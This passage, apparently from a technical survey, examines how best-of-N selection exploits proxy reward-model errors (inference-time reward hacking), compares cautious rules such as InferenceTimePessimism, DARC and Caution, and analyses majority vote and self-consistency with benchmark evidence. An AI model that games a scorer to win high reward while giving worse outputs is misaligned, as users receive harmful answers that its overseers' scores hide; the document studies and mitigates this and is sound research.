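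A very large pool also offers less gain than the growth in proxy scores suggests. Beirami and colleagues show that even when the proxy score decides the winner, the win-rate of best-of-N against a single sample can't exceed N/(N+1). This ceiling is 80% for four candidates, 91% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Going from ten to a hundred raises that ceiling by only about 8 points, but in the example it raises the chance of D from 9.6% to 63.4%.

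Anyone who reports a win-rate for best-of-N should also report the rate of severe failures among the winners, since those are the outputs users receive. A hundred random samples have a 37% chance of containing no D, whereas a hundred winners, each from a pool of a hundred, would include about 63.

### When taking the top score is safe

All the damage in these examples comes from candidates whose scores are too high. The rule is safe when a high score guarantees a correct output. The clearest case is a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. It accepts or rejects the proof, so the score is 1 or 0. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong output. Huang and colleagues give passing a proof checker as an example of what the true reward could be. If that checker is also the scorer, the scorer's error is zero and the term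 that grows with N vanishes.

In that case, more sampling only helps. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one valid proof is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 459. Almost the same calculation made D so likely, but here the rare output is the one the user wants.

Taking the highest-scoring candidate can require a lot of computation. Sriraman and Block prove that even when the score equals the true reward, there are cases in which any rule needs on the order of M samples to match a policy that makes good responses M times as likely. A sound checker may also reject some correct proofs, for instance because a search ran out of time. This lowers the chance of success per attempt, so finding a proof takes more computation, but the checker still accepts no wrong proofs.

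Soundness covers only what the checker examines. Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the user's intended question. If the same language model also translates the question into Lean, a mistranslation that happens to be easy to prove could be accepted, and more attempts would make this more likely. Unit tests are weaker still, because a wrong program can pass all of them, and each additional candidate is another chance to find such a program.

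Even with a perfect checker and a perfect translation, plain best-of-N still returns a candidate when all of them fail and score 0. The guarantee holds only if the system is also allowed to return nothing.

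## Making the highest-score rule more cautious

Few tasks have a sound checker. Without one, a developer who wants a large pool of candidates needs protection against the scorer's worst mistakes. Researchers have proposed two kinds of rule. Some keep the scores unchanged but limit how strongly selection favours high-scoring candidates. Others adjust the scores, for example by subtracting a margin for uncertainty, and then return the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

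The choice matters for an output like D, the rare harmful answer that the scorer ranks above everything else. A rule that never gives a higher score less weight than a lower one can keep D rare, but it can't make D rarer than it would be in a single random sample. An adjusted score can push D below the other candidates, but only if some signal marks D as suspect.

### Limiting how strongly selection favours high scores

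Huang and colleagues separate the size of the pool from the strength of selection in a rule they call InferenceTimePessimism, which adds a second parameter, β, for caution. The rule aims to return each output with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\cdot\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\ 0\right\},$$

where π_ref is the base model's probability and r̂ the proxy score. Outputs that score below the cut-off λ are never returned, and above it the weight rises in a straight line with the score.

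The cut-off λ is a normalising constant, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. To estimate it, the rule draws N responses and finds the λ at which their average weight is 1. It first calculates λ as the average score minus β, which is correct if every response clears the cut-off. If the lowest-scoring responses fall below that λ, the rule drops them and recalculates. In the running example with β = 0.1, the average score is 0.69, so λ is 0.59 and all five outputs stay in.

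The rule then goes through a batch of candidates one at a time and accepts each with probability (r̂ − λ)/(R_max − λ), where R_max is the highest possible score. It returns the first one it accepts. With R_max = 1, the acceptance probability is 3% for B, 27% for A1, 39% for A2, 63% for C and 88% for D. If the rule rejects all N candidates, it returns one more random sample.

D has the best chance of acceptance when considered, but the rule usually stops before D comes up, because it accepts a candidate after about four on average. It returns D on 3.6% of runs. A larger N doesn't change this figure, since N only limits how many candidates can be considered. Extra samples make the estimate of λ more accurate and the random fallback less likely.

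The straight-line weights come from penalizing the χ² divergence from the base model, a measure of distance equal to (C − 1)/2, where C is the coverage coefficient comparing the rule's own output distribution with the base model. Among all distributions over outputs, π_β has the highest average score after subtracting β times this divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scorer's average error on returned outputs can't exceed √(Cε²), where ε² is the average squared error on ordinary samples. The rule is pessimistic in the sense that it penalizes C, which determines how misleading the score could be. The more familiar KL penalty leads to exponential weights, which can multiply the probability of a rare, top-scoring output by a factor exponential in R_max/β.

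For the regret against a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor and for large enough N,

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

β should be small enough for the rule to find good responses but large enough to limit the effect of the scorer's errors. The best choice is β = ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, they add up to about 0.095, compared with 0.19 for the best-of-N bound at its best N (constants dropped in both cases).

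Even with this guarantee, quality doesn't always improve with N. If the rule starts above its guaranteed level, more samples can bring it down to that level, but no further. And β still needs tuning. At β = 0.01 in the running example, the rule returns D on 18% of runs and has a mean value of −0.18.

The experiments are consistent with the theory but don't give a strong reason to switch. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest scorer, InferenceTimePessimism raised Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 0.87% relative to a single sample, while best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.61%. With the strongest scorer, it raised accuracy by 12.44%, slightly less than plain best-of-N. The cautious rule had the higher average in eight of twelve combinations of task and scorer, but many of the differences were within the noise. The comparison also favors the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues used the best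 β they found but tested best-of-N at only one very large pool size. Sriraman and Block interpret the same results as showing that well-tuned best-of-N mostly does better, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needs. All the tasks had right-or-wrong answers, for which tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

Sriraman and Block offer a much simpler rule, which draws N candidates, keeps the top ⌈N/M⌉ by score, and returns one of these at random. When N is no larger than M, this is best-of-N. As N grows beyond M, the rule becomes more like sampling from the base model conditioned on a score in the top 1/M, so no output becomes more than about M times as likely as under the base model. The shortfall in win-rate is then at most about M·ε_pw + 𝓔_M + 1/N, where ε_pw is the scorer's pairwise error and 𝓔_M is the out-of-reach probability. Only the 1/N term depends on N, so the bound falls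 as N grows.

They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do worse than this rule by an arbitrarily large factor when win-rate is the goal, even with the best β. But someone still has to choose M. In the running example, with M = 100 and a very large pool, the rule would return D every time, more often than even best-of-100 does, because D alone makes up the top 1% of scores.

### Softer selection, and tuning it

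*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies two further ways to moderate selection. One is soft best-of-N, which most of the same team introduced earlier. It returns candidate i with probability proportional to exp(t·r̂_i), so the choice is random at t = 0 and approaches best-of-N as t grows.

Best-of-Poisson is best-of-N with a random pool size, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. It very closely approximates the distribution with the highest average score for a given KL divergence from the base model. That distribution is known in theory, but sampling from it directly would require summing over every possible continuation of a text. When Khalaf and colleagues matched the two for average score, the KL divergences differed by at most 0.007, assuming uniformly distributed scores. Best-of-Poisson isn't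 more cautious than best-of-N by itself, but it can be adjusted smoothly through a single parameter, μ.

Here is how these rules perform in the running example. "Very large pool" means the limit as N grows.

| Rule | Setting | Chance of returning B | Chance of returning D | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 4 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.85 |
| Best-of-N | N = 100 | 0.0% | 63.4% | −5.61 |
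| Best-of-Poisson | four candidates on average | 6.6% | 3.9% | 0.76 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.1, very large pool | 4.2% | 3.6% | 0.78 |
| Random pick from the top 1/M | M = 4, very large pool | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.96 |
| Soft best-of-N | t = 5, very large pool | 23.2% | 3.3% | 0.37 |

Soft best-of-N does poorly here because exponential weights gentle enough to keep D rare also allow a good deal of the common error B. Different invented numbers would change that ranking, but every rule in the table would still make D more likely than it is in one random sample. For every rule except best-of-100, the CVaR over the worst 5% of cases is between −7.0 and −8.1, compared with −2.8 for a random sample.

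Khalaf and colleagues also explain why true quality so often rises and then falls. If u is a score's percentile among the base model's outputs, the winner's percentile again has density N·u^(N−1). Increasing N slightly shifts probability from percentiles below e^(−1/N) to those above. At N = 4 the dividing line is the 78th percentile, so extra candidates mostly replace mediocre outputs with good ones. At N = 100 it is the 99th, so extra candidates replace good outputs with those the scorer ranks in its top 1%. If the scorer's mistakes are concentrated there, quality falls. True quality peaks at the N where the gain and the loss cancel, which they call the hacking threshold.

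By their theorem, average true quality can follow only four patterns as selection gets stronger: it rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

They state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50% of outputs are worthless, the next 49% are good, the next 0.99% are worthless, and the top 0.01% are good. Best-of-N then returns a good output 49% of the time at N = 1, 92% at N = 5, 5.5% at N = 500 and 99% at N = 50,000, so the rate changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. The running example meets this condition because its values, in order of score, are −1, +1, +2 and −10.

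Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point, the setting at which a small increase in selection strength no longer changes average true quality. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for this setting numerically. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the true scores from a one-time calibration with a stronger judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. If there is more than one turning point, the solver can return the wrong one.

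A synthetic test used 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, generated with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The proxy score fell as true quality rose, but only among the highest-scoring responses. Even when this affected just the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N had about 10% higher true reward than best-of-N from roughly 50 candidates onwards. In a more realistic test, proxy models with 44 million parameters were trained on a larger reward model's preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuned soft best-of-N reached the peak true reward and stayed there. In runs where the proxy's scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, the best setting was t = 0, which ignores the score altogether. These models are tiny by current standards, so the experiments are weak evidence of where the peak lies for a large one.

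HedgeTune also optimises only the average, so in the running example it would choose N = 4 despite the higher chance of D.

### Several scores per candidate

If a candidate has several scores instead of one, a rule can take account of how much they differ. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, start from a case where n people independently rate each of K candidates, giving candidate y an average rating μ̂(y) with standard deviation σ̂(y). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's true average satisfies

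$$\mu(y) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(y) - c\,\hat\sigma(y)\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}} - (\text{a term equal for all candidates}),$$

for some constant c. The right-hand side is a lower confidence bound, and a cautious rule returns the candidate for which it is highest. The margin grows with K because a larger pool gives luck more chances to produce an undeserved winner, which is the optimizer's curse again. It changes the choice only when candidates differ in σ̂, since taking the same amount off every score leaves the order as it was.

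Their main rule uses the entropic value instead. For scores r₁ to r_n, it is

$$V_\beta = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta r_i}\right).$$

This β is a different parameter from the β in InferenceTimePessimism, although a larger value means more caution in both. The entropic value is close to the mean when β is close to 0 and approaches the lowest score as β grows.

Suppose one candidate has scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another scores 0.65 three times. Their means are 0.70 and 0.65, so choosing the highest mean selects the first. The second candidate's entropic value is 0.65 at every β, while the first's falls from 0.658 at β = 1 to 0.501 at β = 5. The entropic rule therefore selects the second candidate once β exceeds about 1.2. CVaR over the worst third of each candidate's scores also favors the second, by 0.65 to 0.3.

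V_β can be read as the lowest total an opponent could reach by changing how much each rater counts. The total is the weighted average of the raters' scores plus a penalty, based on KL divergence, for moving away from equal weights. At β = 5, the opponent in the example puts 91% of the weight on the rater who gave 0.3.

Two variants of DARC give a developer more direct control. DARC-τ limits the risk premium, which is the gap between the mean and the entropic value, and picks the best candidate within that limit. DARC-ε takes all candidates whose entropic value is within ε of the best and returns the one with the smallest spread. In the example at β = 1, the divisive candidate has a risk premium of 0.042, so DARC-τ with a limit of 0.03 would exclude it. DARC-ε with ε = 0.01 would not pick it either.

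Zou and colleagues tested the rules with human raters on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. One group of raters supplied the scores for selection and a separate group judged the results. The mean rating was 7.56 for best-of-K (their name for best-of-N) and 8.08 for DARC-ε. Over the worst 10% of prompts, the averages were 6.73 and 7.62. DARC-ε helped most on the prompts where people disagreed most. In the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, it improved the rating by 0.125 and tied with best-of-K on 80 of 100 prompts. In the fifth with the most disagreement, it improved the rating by 1.037, with 51 wins, 45 ties and 4 losses.

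The rise in the mean is surprising because a rule that avoids risk normally gives up some average quality. One plausible explanation is that, with few raters, a high average with a wide spread is more likely to be a fluke, so penalizing spread also corrects some overestimates. But the experiment shows what a selector can do when people have already rated every candidate, and hardly any deployed system has those ratings.

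For everyday use, a program rewrites each candidate several times while keeping its style, a reward model scores every version, and the spread of those scores serves as a proxy for human disagreement. The proxy is usable but imprecise. Its rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for mean reward and length. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, 64 were also among the 100 that the proxy ranked highest.

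In this automated setting, DARC-ε reduced the spread but slightly lowered mean reward compared with best-of-K. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MT-Bench, the mean fell from 4.53 to 4.46 and the spread from 6.50 to 5.29. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mean fell from 4.09 to 3.96 and the spread from 3.54 to 2.96. Zou and colleagues also report that DARC does well on a "tradeoff" score, the mean minus a multiple of the spread. DARC maximises nearly the same quantity, so a good score is almost guaranteed, and they treat it only as supporting evidence. The ratings from people who took no part in the selection are much better evidence.

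### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

A reward model is most likely to go wrong on outputs unlike those it learned from. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a response, using ordinary responses from the language model as training data. The prediction tends to be accurate for familiar responses and poor for strange ones, so the rule, called Caution, returns the candidate with the highest

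$$\hat r(y) - w\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2,$$

where T is the reward model's representation, P the prediction and w the strength of the penalty. The idea reverses a technique from reinforcement learning in which an agent gets a bonus for visiting states it predicts badly, to encourage exploration.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with up to 512 candidates and a small reward model, OASST. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, the grade-school problems. They then tested how well it transfers to MATH-500 and to BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best pool size and then at 512 candidates.

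| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% comes from comparing Caution at its peak with the reward model at 512 candidates. When both use 512 candidates, the difference is still large, at 9.6 percentage points.

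On the two harder benchmarks, the best method was to ignore the reward model and return the most familiar response. With 512 candidates, choosing by the reward model's score reduced accuracy on BigBench-Hard to 1.7%, and combining that score with the penalty achieved only half as much as the penalty alone. A penalty can limit the damage from a misleading score, but a developer would first have to notice that the score is misleading.

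Part of the benefit may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues describe one wrong response that the reward model ranked first of 1,000. It was long, worked step by step, and did not use the required answer format. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th, while a short, correct and properly formatted response to another question rose from 976th to first. Since a missing format makes a response unfamiliar, the penalty could raise accuracy on a benchmark like this even if it is poor at detecting bad reasoning.

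The ablations show that the choice of representation matters. When the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at 512 candidates was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for Caution in the same test. A more powerful predictor also did worse, apparently because it learned to predict even strange responses well.

Unlike the rules that limit selection, Caution could make D rarer than it is in a random sample. If D had a penalty of 0.2 and C a penalty of 0.05, their adjusted scores would be 0.75 and 0.80, and D would lose whenever C was in the pool. But C is also rare, and if it had the same penalty as D, D would stay ahead. A large enough penalty would also put C below the ordinary answers. This is a drawback of penalising unfamiliar outputs, since part of the reason for drawing a large pool is to find an unusually good one.

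### Three different things called risk

InferenceTimePessimism and Caution deal with scorer error, where an output has a true quality and the score differs from it. The human experiment with DARC deals with disagreement among raters, who may all report their own satisfaction accurately but want different things. The CVaR figures in that experiment concern variation across prompts, where a system serves most requests well and a few badly.

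Serious errors, disagreement among raters, and uneven performance across topics can easily occur separately. Everyone may like a fluent medical answer that is seriously wrong. A joke can divide an audience without anyone being mistaken. A system can satisfy all raters equally on each prompt, yet do much worse on legal questions than on recipes.

These kinds of spread also need different remedies. More accurate scoring reduces error but doesn't resolve disagreement between people, such as whether a joke is funny. Being cautious about disagreement favours answers that nobody dislikes, which is sensible for a public service but less so for a user whose tastes are known. A rule that handles one prompt at a time has little control over spread across prompts, because it has no way to identify whether a prompt is among the worst 10%. It can only improve the choice on each prompt, and it will still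 return a poor answer if every candidate is poor.

DARC's automated version instead measures how much a reward model's score changes when the wording changes. Zou and colleagues found cases where the score was sensitive to surface form even though people agreed, and others where the score hardly changed even though people disagreed over whether an answer was valid or complete.

### When every scorer has the same flaw

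A confidence bound built from several scorers assumes that they are right on average and that their errors are independent. If they all overrate the same kind of output, each score is the true quality plus a shared error plus individual noise, and the spread among scorers measures only the noise. Adding scorers narrows the margin but doesn't reduce the shared error, so the lower bound can rise above the output's true quality.

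Suppose three scorers give D 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, and give C 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. D's mean is higher by 0.10. At β = 5, the entropic value is 0.950 for D and 0.834 for C, so the cautious adjustment increases D's lead to 0.116.

Reward models are likely to share flaws because they often learn from similar data and start from similar base models. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". When Zou and colleagues combined three reward models, DARC-ε beat best-of-K on 296 prompts, tied on 168 and lost on 36. But the same three models also judged the results, so the test couldn't have detected a flaw they all shared.

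Scoring several rewrites with a single reward model has the same weakness. If the model overrates long or apologetic answers and the rewrites stay long and apologetic, the scores will be consistently too high. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and also tried rewrites that normalise length, formatting and flattering phrases, but these help only with flaws that someone has thought of. Caution has a related weakness because it detects unusual outputs, and a mistake that the language model makes all the time, like B, isn't unusual.

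Limits on selection don't depend on anyone recognising the flaw. If all scorers rank D highest and no penalty targets it, a rule that returns the highest adjusted score returns D whenever it is in the pool. In the same case, a random pick from the top quarter of a large pool returns D on only 4% of runs.

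## Majority vote and self-consistency

Unlike the rules described so far, a majority vote doesn't use a scorer. A reward model's mistakes therefore can't affect which answer is selected, but mistakes by the model that generates the answers still can.

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed the method in 2022 and called it self-consistency. They combined it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A hard problem can often be solved in several ways, so an answer reached by many different chains of reasoning is more likely to be right.

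### How the vote works

The system samples N reasoning chains for one prompt, with enough randomness that they can differ. A program extracts the final answer from each chain, such as an option letter or a number, and converts equivalent answers to one form, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same. It then counts the answers and returns the most frequent one.

Extracting and normalising answers can be difficult. Bay and Yearick couldn't compute a vote from the MATH logs because their program looks for plain numbers and many answers were formulas. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a model that seemed to give 20 different answers on a benchmark with four options, until the analysis excluded replies that matched none of the options. Papers also differ in how they treat chains with no readable answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency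 Backfires*, drops them before the vote, while Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, counts them as wrong.

In the running example, a program that compares exact wordings counts A1 and A2 separately, at 25% and 24%, so B leads with 40% and the vote converges on the common error. If the program counts A1 and A2 as one answer, the correct answer leads B by 49% to 40% and the vote converges on it.

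The vote picks an answer, and several texts may contain it, some with faulty reasoning. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, used a vote on olympiad problems where the whole argument had to be valid. They needed an extra step in which the model chose the best solution among those with the winning answer, and they couldn't vote at all on a problem that asked only for a proof. Long programs and essays have the same difficulty. If no two outputs match, each has one vote and the rule returns one of them arbitrarily. (Voting is the special case of MBR in which two outputs have a similarity of 1 if their answers match and 0 otherwise.)

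### When the most common answer is right

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority decisions in 1785. Suppose there are two possible answers and each of N voters independently picks the right one with probability p. For odd N, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

If each of N independent votes is right with probability p, and p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as N grows. At p = 0.6, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 votes and 98% with 101. If p is below one half, that probability approaches 0. At p = 0.4, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 votes and 2% with 101.

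When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any single wrong answer. The name "majority vote" is inaccurate in such cases, since the winner has only a plurality. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over seven wrong ones. A vote over 100 samples then returns the right answer more than 99% of the time. So the method works best when a model makes many different mistakes.

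The difference between a majority and a plurality can matter a great deal for a weak model. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, Bay and Yearick found that the right answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of problems but was the most common answer on 45%. More than half of the vote's correct answers therefore came from problems where at most half of the samples were right.

How many samples the vote needs depends on the gap Δ between the probabilities of the right answer and its closest rival. After n samples, the right answer leads by nΔ votes on average, while chance moves the lead up or down by something on the order of √n. The lead is safe once nΔ is well above √n, which means n must be well above 1/Δ². Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, make this precise. (This is a different group from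 the one behind InferenceTimePessimism.) They prove that

$$n \ge \frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

samples are enough for the vote to be right with probability at least 1 − δ, and that there are cases where 1/Δ² samples are too few. For 95% reliability, the formula gives 150 samples at a gap of 0.2 and about 15,000 at a gap of 0.02. It is a worst-case guarantee, and with two answers at 0.6 and 0.4 about 65 samples suffice.

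The same paper shows that best-of-N needs only about 1/Δ samples, but it assumes a reward that is highest only at the right answer. The result therefore compares voting with a perfect checker, which makes it a weaker argument against voting than it may seem. The paper justifies the assumption by noting that the model's own probability for each answer is such a reward whenever the right answer is the most likely one. That is true, but nobody knows those probabilities beforehand, and the purpose of the vote is to estimate them.

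### The ceiling set by the most common answer

With enough samples, majority vote selects the model's most common answer to the prompt, whether or not it is correct. Bay and Yearick conclude that accuracy on a benchmark therefore converges to the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. If the model sometimes gives the right answer to a problem but gives a particular wrong one more often, the vote's chance of success falls to zero as the number of samples grows, even though generation coverage rises to one.

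Brown and colleagues had already seen the effect in their repeated-sampling experiments, where majority voting and selection by reward model both levelled off after several hundred samples. The ceiling explains why voting levelled off, but selection by reward model is limited by how well the model ranks the candidates. The two methods can therefore stop improving at about the same point for different reasons.

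Accuracy can also level off much sooner, as in the MATH-500 data, where it stopped improving at about 64 samples. Bay and Yearick measure the variety of answers to a prompt by an effective number, 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each answer. The median effective number was about 13 among 256 samples. They suggest that a vote needs on the order of this many samples, but it can need far more when the top two answers are close. In the running example, with A1 and A2 merged, the effective number is 2.4, yet the vote needs about 300 samples to pick the correct answer over B with 95% reliability.

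For a fixed problem, Bay and Yearick compared five independent sampling sessions and put the remaining correlation between attempts at about 0.0007. Samples on one prompt are therefore close to the independent voters that Condorcet assumed. When more votes don't help, it's usually because the model gives a wrong answer most often. Bay and Yearick's finding that ten thousand attempts at a problem are worth about two applies to estimating accuracy over a whole benchmark, not to voting on a single problem.

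Yu, Tan and colleagues tested a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with up to 30 samples each. As they added samples, accuracy rose and then levelled off on two problems. It fell steadily on problem 3, because the model answered "2" more often than the correct "4". With only three problems and five trials of each, the test is too small to show how common such a decline is.

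### A better average with most problems worse

Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The study drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna fixed the hypotheses on a smaller set of questions before testing them on the remaining 151, where they held.

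Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama. Both findings can hold because voting can gain more on some questions than it loses on others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of 60 questions, where it prefers a wrong answer, and a 55% chance on each of 40 others. One sample per question gets 34 right on average. A majority vote over many samples gets the first 60 wrong and the other 40 right. Accuracy falls by 20 percentage points on each of the 60 questions and rises by 45 points on each of the 40.

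Voting lowers accuracy on most questions, but many of the losses are small because the model was unlikely to be right anyway. Llama's single-sample accuracy is 0.273, barely above the 0.25 that guessing would give. Some losses are large, with accuracy on the worst question falling by 47 percentage points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. On the 151 questions held back for the test, Qwen's average accuracy was 0.318 both with and without voting.

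Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would help considerably. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would raise Qwen's score to 0.486 and Llama's to 0.440, although Bahuguna notes that these figures are several points too high because the same samples are used to choose the number and to score the result. A practical system has no answer key, so it needs another way to tell which votes to trust. The obvious candidate is the winning answer's share of the vote.

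### How much agreement says about correctness

Ding tested this with 265,000 samples from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, at 50 samples per question. Agreement was weakly correlated with correctness in all twelve combinations of benchmark, model and prompt, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (0 means no relation and 1 means identical ordering). The table gives the results on GPQA Diamond. "High agreement" means at least 80% of the samples gave the winning answer.

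| Model | Questions with high agreement | Vote wrong, all questions | Vote wrong, high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, the majority vote was only slightly more reliable when the samples agreed. It was wrong 48% of the time when agreement was high, compared with 52% overall. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate. Its samples agreed less often, and their agreement was a better predictor of a correct answer.

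The data has serious weaknesses. The samples came from 53 people doing a graduate course assignment, each using their own prompts, and nobody recorded the model versions. Some of the GPQA questions appear to have an ambiguous or wrong answer key, which inflates the count of confident errors. Ding repeated part of the study with recorded versions on 48 questions and again found higher agreement for GPT-4.1 at the same accuracy, but that sample was too small to show whether its agreement is also less informative. The 48% figure also comes from prompts without chain of thought, so it doesn't describe self-consistency as people normally use it. With chain of thought, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate at high agreement was 28%, which is lower but still too high for a system that accepts such answers automatically.

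Part of the agreement was unrelated to the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, the winning answer had the same content across orderings on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. A preference for a letter is the same in every sample, so it appears as consensus in the vote. Shuffling the options between samples would be an easy way to reduce this effect.

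Bahuguna found the same weakness in smaller models. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, their shared answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples agreed least.

In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors and find that they stay as frequent or become more frequent as models get larger. They tested four kinds of error detector, including some that don't rely on agreement, and all had trouble with such errors. By Althoubi's account of their results, a detector that measures how much the meaning of the answers varies scored 0.88 on ordinary errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The score (AUROC) is the chance that the detector ranks a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer, so guessing would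 score 0.5. The low score on self-consistent errors is expected, because the detector looks for variation and fifteen identical answers have none, whether they are right or wrong.

Agreement looks much better at separating right from wrong answers on benchmarks where problems range from easy to hard. For two Qwen3 models, Althoubi found AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500, and between 0.81 and 0.89 on four other benchmarks together. Much of this separation probably comes from easy problems that a model gets right every time. A developer who measures agreement on a mixed set of questions could easily overestimate its value on the hard ones, where selection matters most.

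There is less evidence on frontier models. Bahuguna summarises a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. Both models answered correctly about nine times in ten, and 60% of the errors occurred where a model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. The study varied the wording of each question instead of resampling one prompt, so its figures don't translate directly into vote shares. They do suggest that many of an accurate model's errors are stable, so a vote wouldn't remove them.

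### Reasoning makes errors more alike

Most of these measurements come from models that don't reason at length before answering. Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training too, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by testing Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. The study collected 74,944 samples from these two models and four others on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem.

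The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a problem has n wrong samples, of which n_a give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose three of five wrong samples give one answer and the other two give another. The probability that two different wrong samples, picked at random, agree is (3·2 + 2·1)/(5·4) = 0.4. A low value is good for voting because when errors are scattered, a single wrong answer rarely gets more votes than the right one.

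Turning on reasoning raised the index in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so the problems it still gets wrong could be ones with a more tempting mistake. To check this, Althoubi compared only problems on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. The index still rose in all nine combinations that had enough such problems.

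Across all eight configurations on MATH-500, going from one sample to an eight-sample vote removed about a quarter of the errors, both with and without reasoning. The errors that remain with reasoning are harder to outvote, but there are far fewer problems where that matters. The spread of errors can decide the vote when fewer than half of the samples are right, and Althoubi finds that reasoning reduced the average share of such problems from 37% to 14%.

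On problems where fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote was still correct 14% of the time without reasoning and 10% with it, a difference that may be due to chance. Bay and Yearick's figures for the 1-billion-parameter Llama imply a rate of about 31%, though with many more samples per problem. The stronger models in Althoubi's study benefited much less from scattered errors, so Condorcet's simple majority condition describes them fairly well.

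### Weighting votes by the model's confidence

A plain vote gives a careful chain and a muddled one equal weight. An obvious refinement is to give each chain a weight based on how confident the model was while writing it, and return the answer with the highest total. (A reward model could also supply the weights, which brings back the scorer's errors.)

Althoubi tested seven such methods on eight model configurations and five benchmarks, 280 combinations in all. None beat the plain vote by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The results rule out a large benefit from weighting eight samples, but the votes differed so rarely that the tests had little power to detect a small one.

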